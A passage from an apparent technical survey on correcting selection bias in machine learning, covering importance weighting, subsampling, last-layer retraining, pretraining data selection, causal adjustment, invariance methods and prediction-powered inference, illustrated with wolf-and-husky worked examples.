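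Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After enough epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. The networks also tended to agree on individual images. For each weighting, nine networks voted on the label of each test image. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on an image, compared with 78% of single networks that differed only in their starting point. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement across weightings, because a vote of nine networks varies less than a single network's label.

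Weights should arguably have no effect here, because a clear photograph of a cat should be labelled "cat" whatever its weight. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the labels in each class, so that 5% of the pictures that look like dogs were labelled "cat". If cats count more than 19 times as much as dogs, "cat" becomes the favoured label even for pictures that look like dogs, so a classifier that followed the weights would call almost everything a cat. The networks instead memorised the flipped labels, and the weights had surprisingly little effect.

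The researchers also removed part of one class and reduced the other class's weight by the same factor. These weights were correct because the researchers had done the selecting themselves. The networks still assigned too many test images to the larger class.

L2 regularization, one of two common training techniques that brought back part of the effect, adds a penalty for large parameters, which limits how far s can grow. In the example with one wolf and one husky, a penalty that stopped s at 5 would leave the boundary at -0.14. The size of the shift then depends on both the penalty and the weights, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that gives the right shift. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the parameters in this way and did not restore the effect.

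The other technique was batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. After 1,000 epochs, a deeper network still responded to the weights only with batch normalization, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

### Stopping early, changing the loss and discarding data

Since the weights matter early on, a designer could stop training sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together and separated them by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same result with or without weights, and the weights only keep the common classes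 from being learned first.

This experiment was very small and tracked accuracy on the training images. The designer also faces a problem like the one with the L2 penalty, because the effect of the weights now depends on when training stops.

A different loss can keep the effect of the weights from fading. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall as a power of the score instead of exponentially. Suppose the loss for a correct answer is one divided by the size of the score. For the wolf and the husky, the total is then 4/(s(1−b)) + 1/(s(1+b)), which is lowest at b = −1/3 for every s, so more training no longer moves the boundary back. Another candidate is the vector scaling loss, which, according to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), overcomes the problem in networks that can fit all their data.

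But a boundary that responds to the weights may still be in the wrong place. If the loss falls as the cube of the score instead, the boundary moves to -0.17, so its position depends on the power the designer chooses. The photographs contain no wolf or husky between -1 and 1, so they can't be used to determine which position is better.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied networks much larger than needed to fit their training data. Making such networks larger improved average accuracy but could increase errors on rare groups, such as wolves without snow. They recommend removing examples of the common groups, which fixed this problem when giving the rare groups more weight did not. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing examples changed the networks' predictions when weights did not.

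Sagawa and colleagues trace the problem to the network's bias towards rules that leave few examples to memorise. In the wolf sample, the snow rule fits 400 of the 500 photographs and leaves 100 exceptions. Raising the weight of an exception that the network has already memorised makes no difference. But if the designer keeps only 50 of the 200 wolves in snow and 50 of the 200 huskies without it, there are 50 photographs of each combination of animal and background. The snow rule then fails on half the data, so learning it no longer reduces the number of examples the network has to memorise.

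Subsampling discards 300 of the 500 photographs, which reduces the effective sample size to 200, compared with 320 when using weights. In general, the designer would keep each example with a probability proportional to its weight, and so would still have to know the weights.

### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting, a method that needs less computation. It trains the whole network as usual, then replaces only the last layer with one fitted on a separate set containing equal numbers of examples from every group. This works only if the network has learned to recognise both the animal and the snow, and the original last layer gave the snow too much influence.

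Later researchers found that retraining sometimes helped even when the separate set was no better balanced than the original data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They used four standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds, in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. They measured accuracy on the group where each model did worst.

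Hill and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of retraining comes from the group balance of the data. Retraining gave no improvement when the separate set had the same group balance as the training data, but a large improvement when the balance was better. They had first thought that retraining approached the boundary with the widest margin and that this boundary ignored the background. Their results did not support this explanation, because the retrained layer approached that boundary extremely slowly.

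One variant, automatic feature reweighting, needs no group labels. It gives more weight to examples the original network got wrong. An example's weight is proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label and γ is a setting. When γ is 4, a photograph with a p of 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with a p of 0.9. Hill and colleagues found that this works mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. But because the weights come from the network's mistakes, a photograph with the wrong caption would also get a large weight.

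Weights can keep their effect at this stage if the last layer has too few parameters to fit every example, the case that *Thumb on the Scale* studies. But training on equal groups is only right if the target population also has equal groups, as the invented population of wolves and huskies does. If only 2% of real huskies were in snow, a last layer trained on equal groups would match the population as badly as one trained on the web, though it might do better on the rarest group.

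### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Weights should probably keep their effect in pretraining, the long first stage of next-word prediction. Their effect fades only when a network keeps training after it has fitted its examples. Most pretraining text passes through the model once or a few times, and it often allows several next words. "The river rose to" could continue with "two feet", "its highest level" or "the challenge". The model's loss on such text never comes close to zero, so training still has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, and the weights affect that tradeoff.

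Another advantage of a single pass is that every batch of text is new to the model, so the model's loss on it is a fair estimate of its loss on other similar text. With correct weights, each update would on average move the model towards a lower loss on the target population, as the proof for weighting requires.

The argument is incomplete, because the proof by Xu and colleagues that weights matter on inseparable data covers only linear models. Large models can also memorise passages that occur many times, such as a news agency report printed in forty newspapers. Developers who train repeatedly on a small filtered collection, as in the German experiments with seven or more passes, move closer to the conditions of the cat and dog experiments. Even if the effect of the weights lasts, it may be small, for example if selection depends only on the earlier text and not on what comes next.

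Some evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a trained model goes through a small data set several times. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, or passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. The weights would still have had an effect at the usual length of training.

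Most of the evidence on pretraining itself concerns the mix of text sources. In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They compared the default share of each type of source with shares set by two automatic methods, DoReMi and ODM. Both methods improved the model's prediction of text and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

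Changing the mix differs slightly from weighting the loss. Drawing a source twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight if the documents are the same. In a single pass over a large crawl, however, it brings in twice as many different documents, and the model may learn more from those than from the original ones at double weight. Dropping documents also changes the mix, and in the image experiments dropping examples worked when weights failed. These results suggest that the composition of the text matters, but they do not settle whether weights on the loss would. A more direct test would train two models on the same documents in the same order, weight the loss in only one, and compare them on a sample from the target population.

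### What developers match their corpora to

Developers already weight pretraining text by sampling some of it more often or leaving some of it out, but they seldom try to match a target population. Many aim for quality, a term with no agreed definition, as Wu (2026) notes in *Data Optimization for LLMs*.

Importance resampling is the closest relative of inverse-probability weighting. Xie and colleagues proposed a version for language models, DSIR, in 2023. The method draws each document with a probability that depends on the ratio

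P(document | reference text) / P(document | crawl)

Suppose encyclopedic pages make up 2% of a crawl and 40% of the reference text, while forum posts make up 30% of the crawl and 3% of the reference text. Dividing each reference share by its crawl share gives 20 and 0.1, so an encyclopedic page is 200 times as likely to be drawn as a forum post. The arithmetic is the same as for an importance weight, but the numerator comes from text that the developer chose to imitate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes the reference as web sources considered "high-quality". If that means an encyclopedia, the resampled corpus becomes more like one, and text about a flood on Mill Lane becomes even rarer than it was in the crawl.

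Domain weights set the share of training data that comes from each type of source, such as news, code or books. Some developers choose the shares by hand, based on the size and expected importance of each source. DoReMi trains a small model and uses it to set the shares for the large one, while ODM adjusts them during training. Both methods base the shares on a model's loss on each domain, so the mix need not match any population of text or readers.

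A domain weight also applies equally to every document in the domain. If 5% of local news stories are about floods because news outlets don't report on streets that stay dry, doubling the share of local news leaves floods at 5% of those stories. Domain weights can correct for selection between types of source but not within a type, just as weights based on snow alone could not correct the wolf sample.

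### Matching text to benchmarks

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* introduces BETR, a method that selects pretraining text specifically to raise benchmark scores. BETR compares 10 million web documents with the training examples of chosen benchmarks and ranks each document by its closest match. A simple classifier learns to predict which documents rank in the top tenth, then scores the whole collection, and the developer keeps the best-scoring 10% of the text. The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters.

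Models trained on text matched to ten common benchmarks needed 36% to 56% as much computing power as models trained with the best existing filters to reach the same score on those benchmarks. The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same collection.

| Average accuracy | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Text matched to the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
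| Text matched to the 39 others | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| DCLM-Baseline quality filter | 64.8% | 46.3% |

The model matched to the ten benchmarks ranked first on them and third on the others. Matching to a single benchmark had much stronger effects. In a shorter training run, a model scored 48.8% on a trivia test when its training text matched that test, and 15.6% when the text matched HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations.

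Selecting training data that resembled text with a good reputation did not reliably help. In the shorter runs, models trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for text resembling Wikipedia and 60.4% for text resembling a collection of mathematics exercises. The two versions of BETR and the DCLM filter had only 19% of their top-ranked documents in common, so they did not apply the same standard of good text.

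As in the earlier experiments with filters, larger training runs did better with lighter filtering. Keeping the top 3% was best for small runs, but according to the fitted trend, keeping about 30% would be best with a thousand times as much computing power. Keeping more of the crawl does not make the crawl itself representative.

Benchmarks can reasonably describe the target population for a general-purpose model if the designer adopts their tasks as the target. They are arguably the best description available, and the paper makes a similar case for using many of them because each one records a judgment about which tasks are useful. But how often a topic appears in a benchmark depends on which questions its creators collected, not on how often users will need an answer. The experiments also used only English text. A corpus matched to these tests could lose most of its Welsh news, and the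 test scores would not show the loss.

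## Causal adjustment for context

Weighting by inclusion probability aims to recover how often wolves and snow occur together in the target population. A designer who wants a wolf detector may not need to know this. She can instead use causal adjustment, which relies on assumptions about what causes what, such as that snow is no part of what makes an animal a wolf, to train a model whose answer does not depend on snow.

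The designer has to declare which associations are spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, regard this as a judgement that each analyst makes for a particular use. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, put "causal" in quotation marks because the features a designer should prefer depend on the purpose. For example, snow is relevant to whether a hill is a ski slope but not to whether an animal is a wolf.

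### Making label and context independent

One method reweights the training data until label and context are unrelated. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each example with label y and context z the weight

P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

All three probabilities come from the training data. The numerator is how common the combination would be if label and context were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Half the photographs in the wolf sample show wolves, half show snow, and 200 of the 500 show wolves in snow. Each of those 200 therefore gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.4, or 0.625.

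| | Included | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 200 | 0.625 | 125 |
| Wolf without snow | 50 | 2.5 | 125 |
| Husky in snow | 50 | 2.5 | 125 |
| Husky without snow | 200 | 0.625 | 125 |

P(wolf | snow) is now 0.5. These weights are half the inverse-probability weights of 1.25 and 5, so they lead to the same model. The designer needed no inclusion probabilities to choose them because they don't estimate anything about the population. They give 0.5 whether the photographs came from a population in which P(wolf | snow) is 0.5 or one in which it is 0.8. McMilin's argument that balancing selected data cannot recover the true figure is therefore not an objection to these weights, which are not meant to recover it.

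If the true figure is 0.8, the designer has discarded a real regularity. The average penalty on distant photographs from that population is 0.69 instead of 0.50. For a blurred animal in snow whose outline makes a wolf nine times as likely as a husky, the model outputs a wolf probability of 0.9 when the correct probability is 0.97. Sharp photographs are unaffected. Discarding the regularity makes sense if it may not hold where people will use the model, or if mistakes on wolves without snow are especially serious.

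The weights also don't change the overall share of each label. Suppose selection depends only on the animal, and the sample has 400 wolves and 100 huskies, half of each in snow. Label and context are already independent, so every weight is 1, and the model still learns that 80% of distant animals are wolves.

Makar and colleagues assume that label and context don't affect each other. This is reasonable for animals and snow but not for floods and rain. Making floods and rain independent would teach a flood detector that floods are as common on dry days as on wet ones. The method also needs examples of every combination of label and context. Ten yes-or-no contexts and two labels make 2,048 combinations, far more than 500 photographs could cover.

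### Averaging over the context

Back-door adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference, uses the context during training and averages it out afterwards:

Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, applied causal adjustment to text classifiers when the context is recorded for the training examples but not for the test examples. They don't claim that words cause labels, for example that using a certain word causes someone to live in New York.

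The formula resembles the one Bareinboim and colleagues gave for recovering P(label | input), but it uses P(z) where theirs uses P(c | input). In the example with two countries, where wolves made up 90% of snowy photographs from the mild country and 40% of those from the cold one, their formula gave 0.5. If the mild country supplies half of *all* photographs, back-door adjustment gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.65, because it deliberately ignores the fact that a snowy photograph is more likely to come from the cold country.

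When the input itself shows the context, the formula requires the probability that a snowy photograph without snow shows a wolf, although no such photograph can exist. A logistic regression will still produce a number, but that number depends on how the regression divides the association between two features that carry the same information.

Suppose the model has one feature for the snow in the picture, equal to +1 or −1, and one for the recorded context, equal to +v or −v, with a slight penalty on large coefficients. To fit the wolf sample, the two features' contributions for a snowy photograph must add up to ln 4, or 1.39. If v is 1, the penalty splits this total equally between them, and averaging over the context gives 0.65 instead of the unadjusted 0.8. If v is 10, a small coefficient on the recorded context can account for nearly all of the association, so the snow in the picture contributes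 almost nothing and the average is 0.50.

Landeiro and Culotta tried both settings on Twitter messages from 6,000 people, predicting whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the context. They varied how strongly gender was associated with city in the training and test data. When the association changed greatly between the two, the adjusted classifier with v at 10 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than an unadjusted one, and about 15 points more accurate than the adjusted one with v at 1. When the association did not change, it lost at most about 2 points of accuracy.

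Discarding examples until all combinations were equally common worked about as well on Twitter when the association changed a lot, but it was less accurate on average. On film reviews, with horror as the context, it did about ten points worse than the other methods. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing left little training data.

Their hardest test was to identify Canadian politicians' parties from their speeches. The Liberals governed in the earlier Parliament and the Conservatives in the later one, so the training data had no Liberals in opposition. With five examples from the later Parliament, discarding data beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Once there were 58 such examples, adjustment performed best.

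*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the formula to clinical notes from two institutions, with the institution as the context. For web data, the context could be the website, but a crawl has millions of websites, and many will contain only one label.

### Counterfactual invariance

To find out whether a classifier depends on a context, one can change the context and see whether the answer changes. Veitch and colleagues give the example of replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a text whose sentiment a model has to judge. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if

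f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all contexts z and z′

Here X(z) is what the input would have been if the context had been z and everything else had stayed the same. For a photograph of a wolf in snow, X(no snow) is a photograph of the same wolf in the same pose on bare ground.

Nobody has that second picture, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what properties an invariant predictor must have in ordinary data. These properties depend on whether the label influences the input or the input influences the label. If the input influences the label, they also depend on what linked the label to the context.

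| How the data arose | What must be the same in every context |
|---|---|
| The label influences the input | The distribution of predictions among cases with the same label |
| The input influences the label, and a common cause links label and context | The distribution of predictions among all cases |
| The input influences the label, and selection links label and context | The distribution of predictions among cases with the same label |

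(The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that once the context is known, the parts of the input that it doesn't affect are enough to predict the label.)

The first row applies to wolves and huskies because an animal determines how its picture looks. A perfect classifier meets that row's condition because it labels every wolf "wolf", with or without snow. It fails the second row's condition because it labels 80% of the snowy photographs in the sample "wolf", but only 20% of the others. Enforcing the second condition would therefore train the model to mislabel some photographs.

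Product reviews illustrate the other two rows. Suppose a model predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, and the context is the review's tone. Detailed reviews get more votes, detail has nothing to do with tone, and the model uses only detail, so it is invariant. If people who buy books write more cheerfully and vote more often, cheerful and gloomy reviews are still equally detailed, and the model's predictions for them have the same distribution. Now suppose tone and votes have no common cause, but a website mostly keeps reviews that are either cheerful and helpful or gloomy and unhelpful. The cheerful reviews it keeps will be more detailed, and the model will rightly score them higher. The difference disappears only among reviews with the same votes.

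In web data, common causes and selection probably act together. When they do, and the input also influences the label, an invariant predictor is not guaranteed to satisfy either condition. In next-word prediction, the input arguably does influence the label, because writers choose each word based on the ones before it.

A classifier can pass the test without being invariant, because the test compares groups rather than individual cases. A classifier that recognised only grey wolves in snow and only white wolves on grass could be right equally often in both settings. Invariance can also reduce accuracy. Wolf tracks depend on both the animal and the snow, so an invariant classifier cannot use them, however informative they are.

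Veitch and colleagues prove that if the label influences the input, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on the target population. This holds even if selection makes the two populations differ, for example when the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews and the target includes all films. But the share of each label must be the same in both, and selection may depend only on the label and the context. Annotators who prefer typical-looking wolves would violate the second requirement.

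With text, a designer can sometimes replace the context. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, used GPT-4o-mini to replace events such as "husbands set the alarm" in reasoning problems with random letters, during both fine-tuning and use. After fine-tuning on 100 such examples, models with about 3 billion parameters did better than larger models and than ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison with larger models is not entirely fair, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote every question for the small ones. The method also assumes that the events are irrelevant to the answer, which is safe for logic puzzles, but a medical question would be useless without the names of the drugs.

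### Weights and invariance together

Makar and colleagues combined their weights with a penalty on differences in the network's internal representation between contexts. In the weighted data, label and context are independent, so a perfect classifier has the same distribution of predictions in every context and the penalty no longer conflicts with accurate classification.

They tested this on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the context. They left out enough healthy women that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test, sex was unrelated to the diagnosis. Each score is the chance that the model rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

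| | Same association as in training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| No weights or invariance penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only, comparing all patients | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty only, comparing patients with the same diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Pneumonia changes the X-ray, so in theory it is better to compare patients with the same diagnosis, but this worked little better than comparing all patients. Makar and colleagues suspect that splitting each small training batch by diagnosis as well as sex made the penalty too noisy.

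The network with neither weights nor penalty varied widely over its five runs, and the 0.13 gap between it and the best method is only about two standard errors. It also did worse than the weighted network on the unshifted test, where relying on sex should have helped, so something besides the shortcut probably hurt its performance. The gap between weights alone and weights with the penalty is smaller but more certain, at about three standard errors.

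### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs training data from several environments, such as different websites or years, but does not require the designer to name a context. It tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If wolves make up 90% of the snowy photographs on one website and 60% on another, the best classifier for each website would give snow a different weight. A wolf-shaped outline can predict a wolf equally well on both, so the method should keep the outline and drop the snow.

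If the figure is 80% on both websites, snow passes the test just as the outline does. In the mathematical construction in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), spurious features can likewise be identified only if their association with the label differs between environments. Web data may often fail this requirement. Photographers on every website may like wolves in snow, and no year's crawl contains the floods that rose and receded in the dark.

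The method can also reject good predictions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies it to text classifiers, notes that if some causes of the label are hidden, the best predictor can differ between environments even when the causes all work the same way everywhere. In a distant photograph, for example, the animal is hidden, so if one website has more wolves than another, the best guess for a grey dot on bare ground will differ between them.

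In practice, invariant risk minimization and related methods have had mixed results at best. In *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on three styles of picture and tested them on a fourth. Invariant risk minimization scored 31.1% on paintings, 38.7% on cartoons and 44.4% on sketches, while ordinary training scored 40.4%, 54.3% and 58.9%. The networks were not pretrained, which may have put invariant risk minimization at a disadvantage. In the X-ray experiment, a related method called risk extrapolation scored 0.57 on the shifted test, below the network with no correction. Makar and colleagues add that a network flexible enough to fit almost anything can meet the formal goal of invariant risk minimization and still rely on the context.

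### When nobody has recorded the context

A designer who suspects that a model uses a context, but isn't sure which, can start by screening possible contexts. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For each feature that might act as a cue for a label, it takes the training examples that have the feature but a different label. It then checks whether the model predicts the cued label more often for them than when the feature is absent. If the feature were snow and the cued label were "wolf", the examples would be huskies in snow. The check is impossible if the data contain no such examples.

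Once a designer has chosen a context, another model can predict it for each example, but prediction errors weaken the adjustment. Suppose a snow detector misclassifies a random 20% of the wolf sample. It will label 170 wolves as in snow and 80 as not in snow, and 80 huskies as in snow and 170 as not. The weights are then about 0.74 and 1.56 instead of 0.625 and 2.5, and P(wolf | snow) falls only from 0.8 to 0.72.

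In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) measured this effect by adding errors to a recorded context. When the record was accurate, back-door adjustment raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.79 to 0.85. The improvement shrank quickly as they added errors.

Their remedy starts from the fact that random errors make the correlation between label and context look too small. In the wolf sample the true correlation is 0.6, and with the faulty detector it appears to be 0.36. They estimate the true value as

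observed correlation × √(1 + V_e/V_z)

where V_e is the variance of the detector's errors and V_z is the variance of the predicted context minus V_e. For the snow detector these are 0.16 and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and the formula gives exactly 0.6. They then change some of the predicted contexts until the correlation matches the estimate. In some settings this worked about as well as having the true context. It depends on knowing the detector's error rate, which they estimated from separate examples with a known context.

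Other methods infer the context from a model's mistakes. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased classifier and gives more weight to examples it gets wrong, on the assumption that they show a rare context. But a classifier can also fail because an example is hard. Qi and colleagues compared Learning from Failure with ordinary training and with their own method, IRMCon-IPW, on coloured digits and on photographs of actions such as throwing, which mostly took place on grass. The percentages in the first column are the share of training examples with the usual context for their class.

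| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | IRMCon-IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.9% | 20.4% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| Digits, 95% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 92.2% |
| Actions, 99% | 52.9% | 48.1% | 55.3% |
| Actions, 95% | 65.2% | 60.6% | 67.9% |

Learning from Failure helped greatly when colour almost determined the digit, but it made the action classifier worse than it was without correction. When the digits' colours were already balanced, reweighting based on mistakes also gave much lower accuracy than ordinary training. Applying such a method to data with little bias may therefore make the model worse.

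IRMCon-IPW estimates the context from features that distinguish pictures within a class and work in the same way for every class, rather than from the classifier's mistakes. Qi and colleagues look for such features because grass, for example, looks the same whatever the people on it are doing. They then weight the examples according to the estimated context.

The method needs no context labels, but it uses information from outside the biased data. Gui and Ji cite a proof that models cannot generalise beyond their training distribution without some additional information. Here, part of that information came from a validation set with balanced contexts, which the researchers used to select the best version of each model. The method also fails when a context appears in only one class. Nearly all the pictures of diving showed a pool, and Qi and colleagues conclude that only outside knowledge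 could separate diving from pools.

### How much an omitted variable could matter

If the context can be neither recorded nor inferred, a designer can still use sensitivity analysis to assess how much harm the missing context could do. Frauen and colleagues mention this method as a way to quantify possible bias in the development of language models. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) develops it for a model's average loss on a target population for which only unlabeled texts are available.

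They start from a doubly robust estimate, which combines weights with predictions of the loss. Both can use only a numerical representation of each text. The omitted variables include facts about the writer that the text doesn't state, and details in the text that the representation loses. Lin and colleagues assume that if one knew the full text and all the missing variables, the expected loss would be the same in both populations. They also assume positivity. The error of the estimate is then at most

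ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

σ, the typical error in predicting the loss, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven, are calculated from the data. C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in the loss the omitted variables would explain, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are related. These three cannot be calculated from the data.

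The distant photographs show why. The omitted variable is the animal, which the photographer could see but the picture doesn't show. A model that answers 0.8 with snow and 0.2 without has an average loss of 0.50 on the web sample. Weights based on snow alone are all 1, so the estimate for the population is also 0.50, but the true loss is 0.92. Here σ is 0.555, C_D is 0.75 and the other three quantities are 1, so the bound is 0.42, equal to the error. If the same photographs had come from the population where P(wolf | snow) is 0.8, C_D would be 0 and the estimate would be correct.

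Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with known information. A designer can hide some features from the model, measure how much they would have mattered, and assume, without any guarantee, that the unknown variables matter about as much.

One experiment used GPT-4.1's results on competition mathematics problems, which it had probably seen in training, to estimate its score on altered versions. The standard estimate was too high, especially for problems whose underlying logic had changed. The bound on the estimate fell to the true score when omitted variables were assumed to be strong enough. But such an assumption can close almost any gap, so this doesn't show that the bound would have predicted the score.

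Training a model to minimise the bound is a better test. On product reviews with artificial labels, the researchers hid some of the features that determined the label and calculated the correct strength directly. The advantage over standard doubly robust training grew as the hidden features became more important. On two real tasks, they had to try a range of values for the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D, and they needed labels from the target population to choose among them. The best value was about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different website, and performance declined at higher values.

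## Information from outside the sample

A biased sample can reverse the relationship between a feature and an outcome even if every record is accurate. The benchmark *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) trains standard machine-learning methods on such samples. It changes only which cases are in the training sample and keeps the test population fixed, so the effect of the bias is not mixed up with that of a change in population. The data are tables, such as records of house sales or patients, not web pages.

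### Reversing a relationship by choosing the cases

The benchmark uses 200 public data sets, and half of each serves as the test population. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues fitted a linear model to the other half, the training pool. Each feature's coefficient in such a model is the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one unit. They then used a greedy search to find subsets of the pool in which chosen coefficients were larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. They scored each case by how far it would push the coefficient in the desired direction, started with the highest-scoring cases, and added more until the coefficient met the target or the pool ran out. This produced about 15,500 biased samples.

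Suppose a pool of 1,000 house sales records only the size and price of each house, though condition also affects the price.

| | Price | Sales in the pool | Sales selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, good condition | £450,000 | 250 | 0 |
| Large, poor condition | £250,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Small, good condition | £350,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Small, poor condition | £150,000 | 250 | 0 |

On average, large houses cost £100,000 more than small ones in the pool, but £100,000 less in the selected sample. A model trained on the selected sales will predict £250,000 for a large house and £350,000 for a small one.

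Testing the reversed model on held-out sales from the same sample doesn't reveal that it fails on the whole pool. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. The reversed model has an R² of 1 on the held-out sales and -0.6 on the whole pool. The best model for the pool, which predicts £350,000 for a large house and £250,000 for a small one, has an R² of 0.2 on the pool and -3 on the held-out sales. A designer who used the held-out sales to choose between the two models would therefore pick the reversed one.

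Weights cannot repair this sample, just as they could not make up for the missing huskies in snow. Invariance methods would also fail, because the reversed relationship is the same in any random subdivision of the sample.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues compared seven methods, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, training each once on the pool and once on each biased sample. For classification they measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The biased samples lowered average AUC by 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the method, and average R² by 0.35 to 0.45. The R² of a simple linear method fell from 0.52 to about 0.10, so a less flexible model did not prevent the drop.

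These averages do not show how large the problem is in practice, because the researchers built the biased samples to hurt performance and kept only those that lowered AUC or R² by at least 0.1. In a separate analysis of 27 data sets that allowed every setting, the samples that could start from the smallest share of the pool lowered AUC by 0.08 to 0.12 and R² by 0.09 to 0.23. That analysis leaves out two methods that did much worse. Some of the loss may also come from sample size, since a biased sample could contain as little as a tenth of the pool.

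The "population" is also the other half of a public data set, which may have selection bias of its own. People don't choose web photographs by how badly a linear model predicts them, so the benchmark is better evidence that validation on the same sample can miss a severe error than of how often such errors occur.

### Labels from the target population

Anyone who has bought a house would be suspicious of the reversed coefficient. A designer without that knowledge could look up 50 random sales, 25 of each size. The difference in average price would have a standard error of about £28,000, so if the true difference is £100,000, this sample would almost certainly show the correct direction, unlike the 500 selected sales.

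Training a model usually takes many more labels than checking one relationship, but even a few labels can help. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) cites work by Zeng and colleagues on models that use a language model's representation of each row of a table. When the relationship between features and outcome changed, these models were consistently robust only when they had a few labelled examples from the target population.

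Random sampling is expensive when the important cases are rare. Among 1,000 random streets in heavy rain that look like the blurred one described earlier, only 10 are flooded. A designer could find more floods for the same money by photographing one in ten streets near the river and one in a thousand elsewhere. Each photo near the river would have a weight of 10, and each photo from elsewhere a weight of 1,000. Darmon and colleagues regard such weights as correct because the designer set the sampling rates, whereas weights estimated from recorded variables depend on a model of the selection.

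Data collected to fill a gap, without known sampling rates, provide examples of the missing cases but do not show how common those cases are. Five hundred staged photographs of huskies in snow would help a network recognise such a husky when the animal is clearly visible, but would not show whether P(wolf | snow) is 0.5 or 0.8 for distant animals. Similarly, ObjectNet's photographs include objects in odd positions, and the captions that Kamath and colleagues commissioned include statements about what is absent, but neither dataset shows how often these occur in the world.

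### Combining cheap labels with good ones

Good labels may be slow to collect as well as expensive. One team at Meta needed to know whether customers would fail to pay, which takes at least 60 days to find out. Darmon and colleagues report that a model predicting this outcome in advance matched the eventual direction of an experiment's effect in 23 of 27 comparisons. They judged the model safe for deciding whether an effect was positive, but not for measuring its size.

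Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few good labels to correct the average of many predicted ones. Like the doubly robust estimate, it starts from the average predicted label over all cases and adds the average difference (good label minus predicted label) over the cases that have both.

Suppose a classifier labels 56% of 100,000 random photographs from the target population as wolves. Zoologists check a random 400 of the 100,000 photographs and find 200 wolves. The classifier found 220 in the same 400, because it labeled 30 huskies as wolves and 10 wolves as huskies. Its estimate is therefore 5 percentage points too high on the checked photographs, so the corrected estimate for the population is 51%. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 expert labels alone. Matching that precision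 without the classifier would take about 1,000 expert labels.

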